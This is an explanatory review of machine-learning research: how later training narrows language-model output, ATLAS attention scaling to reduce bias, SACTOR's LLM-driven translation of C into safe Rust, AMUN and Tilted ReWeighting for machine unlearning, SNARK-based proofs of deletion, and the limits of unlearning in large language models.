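For the human-written reviews, they took ten reviews of each of 742 books from the review site Goodreads. Five models then wrote up to ten reviews per book, and a classifier marked every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose average score was above 0.95, which means every review was positive, since each book had at most ten.

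| Reviewer | Training after pre-training | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | n/a | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | none | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | imitation of example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | human feedback | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | human feedback | 100% |
| GPT-4 | human feedback | 100% |

The classifier somewhat exaggerates the variety among humans. It was 91.3% accurate on a standard test, and at that rate it would label ten out of ten positive reviews correctly only about 40% of the time, if its errors were independent. These errors can't explain the differences between the models, because the same classifier was used for all of them.

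Those differences are the main evidence about the cause. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat both started from Llama-2, which was nearly as varied as the Goodreads users, so the narrowing must have come mostly from later training. Wu and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, the non-private form of the three-stage training described above. It rewards the answers people prefer, which tend to be pleasant. But the comparison doesn't isolate that step, because Llama-2-chat's developers also gave it example answers to imitate, and its data differed from Vicuna's. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain some of Vicuna's cheerfulness.

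Besides having a narrower range of sentiment, the generated reviews covered fewer topics per book, and a topic with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" appeared much less often than in the human reviews.

The second task was programming. The team took 100 easy problems from the competition site Codeforces, each with 20 correct human solutions, and collected at least 20 correct solutions per problem from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' narrowness was partly an advantage in this task. Their attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and their correct programs ran faster and used less memory.

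The models' solutions were also much more alike than the human ones. A plagiarism detector gave the human solutions a score of zero on every problem and the models' solutions very high scores. The team also had GPT-3.5 list the algorithms in each program and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, a program that uses sorting and a greedy search and one that uses sorting and recursion share one item out of three, so they score 0.33. On most problems, the models' solutions scored high. This comparison used only correct programs, so the similarity isn't a result of fewer mistakes. The team warns that if many companies use such code, the same security flaw could appear in all of their products, but they did not look for shared flaws.

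Several simple remedies failed. The team raised the temperature, a setting that increases the chance of picking less likely tokens, and also tried starting at a very high temperature and lowering it over the first 50 tokens. They also sampled from a wider range of tokens and asked for reviews in the voice of a particular person. Asking for a particular voice reduced Llama-2-chat's share of uniformly praised books from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. GPT-4's share fell only to 97.6%.

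At a temperature of 1.5 with no limit on the choice of tokens, the output was so random that only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews passed a basic fluency check. The team did not try simply asking for a critical review, so the results show only what models do by default.

Wu and colleagues note that carelessly restoring the full range of human writing would bring back toxic material that developers deliberately trained out. The researchers also had to guess which data the models had learned from.

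### ATLAS: reducing bias through attention

The earlier remedies all worked from outside the model. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) instead tried to correct social bias by changing the model's attention while it answers. Like SAT Probe, their method, ATLAS, uses the attention from the last token of a question to the words that matter for the answer.

It deals with questions that offer two people and no grounds for choosing between them. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio is

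b = P(favoured answer) / P(other answer)

An unbiased model would have a ratio b of 1. To average over many questions, the team converts each ratio to exp(1 − b), which is 1 for an unbiased model, 0.37 if one answer is twice as likely as the other, and 0.14 if it is three times as likely.

For each question, ATLAS first chooses which layers to change. In every layer, it averages the heads' attention from the last token to the first token of the favoured answer, then selects the three layers with the highest averages. These are usually in the last third of the model. The researchers had expected that comparing the attention to the two candidates would work better, but this reduced bias less in every category they tested.

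ATLAS then multiplies the attention to the favoured answer in those layers by a factor λ between 0.01 and 1. It starts with the highest-ranked layer, tries up to 11 values, and keeps the one that brings b closest to 1 before moving on to the next. This takes at most 33 trials per question, whereas testing every combination would take 1,331. ATLAS does not change the model's weights.

The team used three datasets of questions about age, race, religion and other characteristics. The score rose in every category for all four main models:

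| Model | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.313 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.190 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.173 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.127 |

The abstract gives an average improvement of 0.28 points, but these four figures average about 0.20. The newer Llama models gained the least, partly because they were less biased to begin with. GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is, rose by only 0.34% on average.

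The score was almost certain to rise, because ATLAS picks λ for each question by checking which value brings b closest to 1, and the score then measures how close b is to 1 on the same questions. The researchers knew of this kind of problem. In an earlier version of *Attention Speaks Volumes* (2024), they explained that they did not adapt the bias score of BBQ, their largest dataset, because treating nearly equal probabilities as "do not know" would have favoured ATLAS by design. Their own score has the same flaw, which also makes the comparison with PASTA, a rival that ATLAS beat by 0.10 points on GPT-J, somewhat unfair, since PASTA relies on attention heads chosen in advance.

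The test of where to intervene is more convincing. On GPT-J, scaling attention in the layers ATLAS selected reduced the bias ratio more than scaling it in random, middle or bottom-ranked layers. Changing the attention therefore changes the answer, which the SAT Probe experiments had not tested. This doesn't show that prejudice is stored in those layers, because ATLAS selects the layers that attend most to the favoured answer. Reducing the strongest attention would probably have the largest effect whether the preference came from a stereotype or from a fact.

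Equal probabilities may not look fair to the user. After the intervention, GPT-J switched its preferred answer in 26% to 83% of cases, depending on the category. It might now name the grandson instead of the grandfather, with no more reason, when the right reply is that the text doesn't say. Someone also has to tell ATLAS who the two candidates are and that the question is ambiguous. If the story had mentioned that the grandfather couldn't work his phone, equalizing the probabilities would make the correct answer less likely. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) looks for bias in individual attention heads instead of whole layers.

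### SACTOR: translating C into Rust

The Chandrasekaran Group's publication list also includes several security papers. In one from 2024, Qilong Wu and Chandrasekaran showed that a user can remove a leading watermark for machine-written text. A larger project uses language models to make old software safer.

Much of the world's basic software is written in C, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a C function that creates a list of numbers. The function reserves memory and returns its address, and the programmer who calls it must release that memory later. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory. If they release it and then use the address again, the program may read or overwrite something else, which attackers can exploit.

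Rust is a newer language that prevents most such errors. Every piece of memory has one owner, and the program releases it automatically when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the memory, but the compiler allows either many readers or a single writer at a time, and rejects code that breaks these rules. Programmers can bypass some of the checks by marking code as "unsafe". In the team's tests, all the output of C2Rust, an older rule-based translator, contained unsafe code, so the translated programs had few of Rust's protections.

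The team's tool, SACTOR, splits a C program into data types, global variables and functions, and translates each piece after the pieces it depends on. The work takes two steps:

1. C2Rust converts the data types and a language model converts the rest, staying close to the original and using unsafe code where necessary.
2. The language model rewrites the result as ordinary Rust with no unsafe code. An analysis tool called Crown tells it which pointers own their memory, which refer to arrays and which can change the data they point to.

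After each step, SACTOR puts the new Rust function into the original C program and runs the program's own tests. This is simple after the first step because the function still accepts C data. After the second step, it no longer does, so the language model must also write a harness, a wrapper that converts data between C and Rust formats. If the code fails to compile or fails a test, the model receives the error and tries again, up to six times.

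The first version of the paper tested five models on two sets of 100 short programs. These are the success rates after each step:

| Model | TransCoder-IR, step 1 | TransCoder-IR, step 2 | CodeNet, step 1 | CodeNet, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 93% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 50% | 78% | 73% |
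| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 54% | 86% | 84% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model of the five that reasons at length before it answers. It did best on TransCoder-IR, which has the more complicated programs, but used five to seven times as many tokens as GPT-4o. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Rachel Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that its internal name was "Strawberry". Chandrasekaran commented on o1 in UIUC news.

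Larger programs were harder to translate. GPT-4o translated all of a small program for parsing web addresses in the first step, but only 10 of its 23 functions passed the second. The other 13 may have been correct, but the model could not write working harnesses to test them. The version of the paper for the 2026 ACL conference added a harder test, a 50-sample subset of CRust-Bench, which consists of real C projects. SACTOR's success rate there was 85% for the first step and 52% for the second, so the main obstacle was the step that provides the safety, removing the unsafe code.

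A translation that passes SACTOR's tests may still behave differently from the original. The tests cover only some inputs, and a function that takes a single 32-bit number has about four billion possible inputs. The tests can therefore miss errors in rare cases, such as an empty file or a very large number. Zhou and colleagues call their standard "soft equivalence" for this reason, and chose it because stricter methods struggle with real programs. The memory safety of the finished code is more certain because the Rust compiler checks it regardless of what the tests cover. A translated program could therefore be free of memory errors and still calculate the wrong result.

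The US defence research agency DARPA supports work on this problem at Illinois. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes the programme, which aims to translate C into Rust automatically and as well as a skilled Rust programmer would. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. The University of Illinois' *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* reports that one award went to a team from Illinois, Wisconsin-Madison, Berkeley and Edinburgh. In their project, ForCLift, the researchers aim to use formal verification to prove mathematically that a translation is correct, even for inputs that tests miss.

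Other researchers are working on both translation and verification. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) give the language model more freedom over how to translate, within guardrails. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) uses AI to help prove that the translated program is faithful to the original.

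## Unlearning measured against a retrained model, 2025 to 2026

A retrained model still gets most of the deleted examples right. In *AMUN* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran trained an image network from scratch on nine-tenths of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 94.5% of the left-out images and 94.3% of the test images. It was more confident on the images it had trained on.

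A good deletion should therefore lower the model's confidence on the forget set without forcing errors. Many earlier approximate methods force errors by training the model on the deleted images with false labels, or by reversing gradient descent to raise its error on them. But a deleted photograph of a cat looks much like the remaining cat photographs, so a model can't misclassify all the deleted ones and stay accurate on the rest.

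### AMUN: lowering confidence with altered images

The Illinois team's method, adversarial machine unlearning (AMUN), also uses wrong labels, but attaches them to altered copies of the images. The Chandrasekaran Group lists the paper under its conference title, *Not All Wrong is Bad*.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For an image x with the correct label y, it is an image x′ within a small distance ε of x for which the model's answer is not y. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. AMUN works as follows:

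1. Starting from a deleted image, search within a small ε for an adversarial example. The search takes 50 steps, each of which shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error.
2. If the model's answer is still correct, double ε and search again.
3. Once the answer changes, save the altered image with the wrong label that the model gave it.
4. After doing this for every deleted image, fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on the altered images and the deleted images together. Add the retain set if it is available.

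Suppose the deleted image is a cat that the model labels "cat" with 99% confidence. The search finds nothing at ε = 0.1 or 0.2, but at 0.4 it finds a version that looks the same to a person but the model labels "dog". Fine-tuning now includes two nearly identical images, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog". To fit both, the model has to move the boundary between the classes closer to the original, and its confidence in "cat" might fall to 85%. The model still labels the image correctly, but no longer responds to it as it would to a training image.

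The model keeps its accuracy for two reasons. It already labelled the altered picture "dog", so training on that label doesn't contradict what it has learned. The altered picture is also much closer to its original than any other training image is, so the boundary moves only in the small region around the original.

The team tested this explanation by replacing the altered images with other mislabelled data. They tried the original images with the same wrong labels, the original or altered images with different wrong labels, and images with random changes of the same size. All of these reduced test accuracy more than AMUN's images did, especially without the retain set. After fine-tuning on AMUN's altered images alone, the model stayed fairly accurate even though every label was wrong.

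A developer using AMUN has to process the forget set, the data to be deleted, once more before discarding it. When that set was very large, the team got somewhat better results by leaving the original images out of the fine-tuning.

### How close AMUN came to retraining

In the main tests, the team made ResNet-18 models unlearn a random 10% or 50% of their CIFAR-10 training images, called the forget set. They ran each method 27 times, using different starting models and forget sets. They compared AMUN with several earlier methods, including SalUn, which trains on random wrong labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set.

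The last column gives the AUROC, in percent, of a strong membership inference attack used to distinguish deleted images from test images. A score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Share deleted | Method | Retain set used | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on test images | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retraining | yes | 94.5% | 94.3% | 50.0 |
| 10% | AMUN | yes | 95.5% | 93.5% | 50.2 |
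| 10% | SalUn | yes | 96.3% | 93.1% | 50.9 |
| 10% | AMUN | no | 94.3% | 91.7% | 52.2 |
| 10% | SalUn | no | 100% | 94.5% | 61.1 |
| 50% | Retraining | yes | 92.1% | 91.9% | 50.0 |
| 50% | AMUN | yes | 93.5% | 92.4% | 50.0 |
| 50% | SalUn | yes | 96.7% | 92.0% | 50.9 |
| 50% | AMUN | no | 92.8% | 89.4% | 52.6 |
| 50% | SalUn | no | 100% | 94.6% | 62.5 |

The paper's claim that the attack did no better than guessing is based on the runs with the retain set. Without the retain set, the attack scored 52.2 against AMUN, slightly better than guessing. The attack scores only about 64 when it compares ordinary training images with test images, so 52.2 is roughly a sixth of the way from guessing to that score.

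AMUN's advantage over other methods, however, is largest without the retain set. SalUn was already within a point of random guessing when it could use that set. Without it, the model still classified every deleted image correctly after SalUn, which suggests that the best settings the team found for SalUn hardly changed the model. Gradient ascent, a reversed form of training that the team credits to Thudi and colleagues, cut test accuracy to 5% when 10% of the data was deleted.

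The attack compares the model's confidence on an image with that of 128 reference models, half of which were trained on that image. None of the reference models was treated with AMUN, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who knows the method and practises on models treated with it.

AMUN also did better than the other methods when the team deleted 5,000 images in five batches of 1,000. It worked best when they searched for new adversarial examples after each batch, because every deletion shifts the model's boundaries slightly.

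### Smoothness and transfer

The theory behind AMUN concerns the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, which Thudi and colleagues called verification error. For one deleted image and one step of fine-tuning, the team proved that

‖w_AMUN − w_retrained‖² ≤ ‖w_original − w_retrained‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C)

Here δ is the distance between the image and its altered copy, L limits how fast the model's output can change as the image changes, and β limits how sharply the error surface curves. C combines several error terms and is larger when the altered image strongly misleads the original model and the retrained model gives it the same wrong label. If C is greater than Lδ, the step is certain to bring the model closer to the retrained one.

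In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral dissertation at Illinois, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) identifies two factors from this result, smoothness (a low L) and transfer (the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another). A separate study found that smoother models also have more transfer, so a developer who controls smoothness improves both.

The proof assumes that the error surface has a single bowl shape, which is not true of neural networks, so it suggests what matters but doesn't guarantee the result for them. Smoothing the networks lowered L but also raised δ, as over 97% of the altered images were further from their originals than in ordinary networks.

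AMUN still worked well on these smoothed networks. The attack scored 49.6 even without the retain set, but there was less for it to detect, since it scored only 54 when telling the remaining training images from the deleted ones in a smoothed network retrained without the forget set. Smoothing also lowered the retrained network's test accuracy from 94% to 89%.

### Deleting a whole class

The dissertation also covers removing an entire class, such as every car. A version of this work appeared at ICML 2026 as *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*. Chandrasekaran sat on the dissertation committee, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny thanks him for working closely on most of the projects.

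Standard tests check that the model no longer answers "car", but they overlook what it answers instead. A model that never trained on cars will tend to call them trucks, the most similar class left. Many unlearning methods suppress "car" without reproducing this shift. The following figures are invented to show the difference for one photograph of a car:

| | Car | Truck | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
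| Original model | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| "Car" removed, the rest scaled up | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Tilted ReWeighting | 0% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

The nearest-neighbour attack exploits this difference. An attacker gives the model photographs of cars and looks at the probabilities it assigns to neighbouring classes such as "truck". If these probabilities differ from those of a model that never trained on cars, the attacker can infer that the developer removed the class.

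Tilted ReWeighting, the proposed defence, calculates a target probability for each remaining class y:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(β · s_y) / Σ_z p(z | x) · exp(β · s_z)

The sum runs over the remaining classes z. Here p is the original model's probability, and s_y measures how similar class y is to the deleted class, based on the weights in the model's last layer. The constant β, unrelated to the one in the AMUN bound, sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 the formula only scales up the remaining probabilities. The experiments used β = 10, and the last row of the table follows from similarities of 0.3 for trucks, 0.1 for ships and 0 for frogs. The developer then fine-tunes the model to produce these probabilities for examples of the deleted class while continuing to train it on the other classes.

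The nearest-neighbour attack exposed large failures that a standard membership test had missed. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 96 on the standard test, close to the retrained model's 100, but only 10 on the nearest-neighbour test, where the retrained model scored 95. Tilted ReWeighting scored 98 on the standard test and 96 on the nearest-neighbour test.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that the method reduced the gap to retrained models by 46% on the nearest-neighbour attack and by 19% on U-LiRA, compared with the best earlier method in each case. In U-LiRA, the attacker applies the unlearning method to their own models and learns to distinguish the results from retrained models.

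The 19% comes from a variant that changes only two randomly chosen layers. The U-LiRA attack identified this variant's results with 67.7% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the standard version of Tilted ReWeighting and 71.9% for the best earlier method. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an attacker who practises on the method can still often detect the deletion.

### Proving that a deletion took place

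All these tests assume that the tester can compare the model with a retrained one, but a user who asks a company to delete a record usually can't. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* why the user couldn't verify the deletion even by inspecting the model's weights. Other records can have nearly the same combined effect on training as the deleted one, so training with or without it can produce the same weights. A dishonest company could therefore keep the record and claim that it trained the model on a dataset without it.

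Chandrasekaran was the third of six authors, and the paper appeared at a conference on trustworthy machine learning in April 2025. The team proposes that the company prove it carried out a deletion procedure both sides had agreed on.

The proof relies on two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two pieces of data with the same hash is practically impossible. A SNARK is a short proof that someone ran a computation correctly, and others can check it without seeing the private data involved. After each update, the company publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It also publishes a proof that:

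- it applied the agreed training or deletion procedure to the previous model;
- it has not removed anything from the list of deleted records;
- no record is on both lists.

Each user who asked for a deletion then receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list, and so not in the training data. If the company later put the record back, it could no longer produce a valid proof. Users also have to check every later update, or trust an auditor to do so.

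The team made these measurements on very small models. In every row but the last, the model is a linear regression trained on 100 records of ten numbers each, and each deletion removes ten records.

| Step | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deletion by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Deletion by subtracting the records' saved weight changes | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
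| Deletion by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The time grew in proportion to the dataset's size and rose steeply with the model's complexity, so this version of the method is far from usable on a modern language model. Proving approximate deletion took less computation than proving retraining. But the proof shows only that the company followed the procedure, so it is valid even if the procedure removes little of a record's influence.

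The guarantee has two other gaps. A company could add the same data again under a fake user's name, and the system would treat it as a new record. The company could also serve customers a different model from the one its proofs cover. Eisenhofer and colleagues left the first problem open and pointed to separate methods for the second.

### Language models

The experiments on AMUN and Tilted ReWeighting used only image classifiers, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues list language models as an open question. AMUN depends on changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. Text has no obvious equivalent, because replacing a single token can change the meaning of a sentence. Tilted ReWeighting needs a fixed set of classes, and a request to delete facts about a person doesn't correspond to a class.

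The retrained model is also a much harder standard to apply. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining a large language model costs so much that most researchers use indirect measures instead. Often nobody can say what the retain set should be. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same Hong Kong group, points out that a fact may come from many unknown training records, so an assembled forget set may miss some of them.

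The indirect measures can mislead. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the researchers applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to remove scientific abstracts and code. One version of gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set, the data to be removed, from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set raised accuracy back to about 77%.

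This recovery is weak evidence that the information was still in the model, because a model that had never trained on those texts would also improve after training on them. Xu and colleagues found that training on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly. This is stronger evidence, since that text doesn't contain the deleted material. They suggest that small changes near a model's output can lower its scores while leaving its internal representations largely intact.

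Repeated deletion requests caused more damage. In some runs, performance collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. Further training reversed the collapse in only some of these runs. The team found one case that looked like the ideal result, a lasting loss limited to the forget set.

People use "unlearning" for two different goals, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate names for them in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples and is measured against a model retrained without them. Unlearning, in their sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour and is measured against a model that never trained on any example of it, including examples missing from the forget set.

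Untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to a model. If a developer deletes ten ordinary cat photographs from thousands, successful untraining may leave the model almost unchanged, because it can still classify those ten from what it learned from the others. Unlearning the concept of cats would require a large change. AMUN's random deletions are untraining. When a developer deletes a whole class, the two goals coincide because the forget set contains every example of the concept.

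The distinction also determines which tests make sense. If a developer wants to remove instructions for making a weapon, a membership inference attack on the forget set is the wrong test, because the attack could fail completely while the model still produces instructions it learned from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods worked when the developer had identified all the corrupted training data but failed badly when the developer had found only part of it. Their definition also has a limit, because some abilities draw on so many kinds of examples that no clear subset of the training data corresponds to them.

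Even perfectly removing information from a model's weights might not satisfy a deletion request, because many chatbots and AI agents also keep information in search indexes, saved conversations and long-term memory. Xu and colleagues argue in their survey that a developer must also trace and remove these copies, then check that later updates don't bring the information back.
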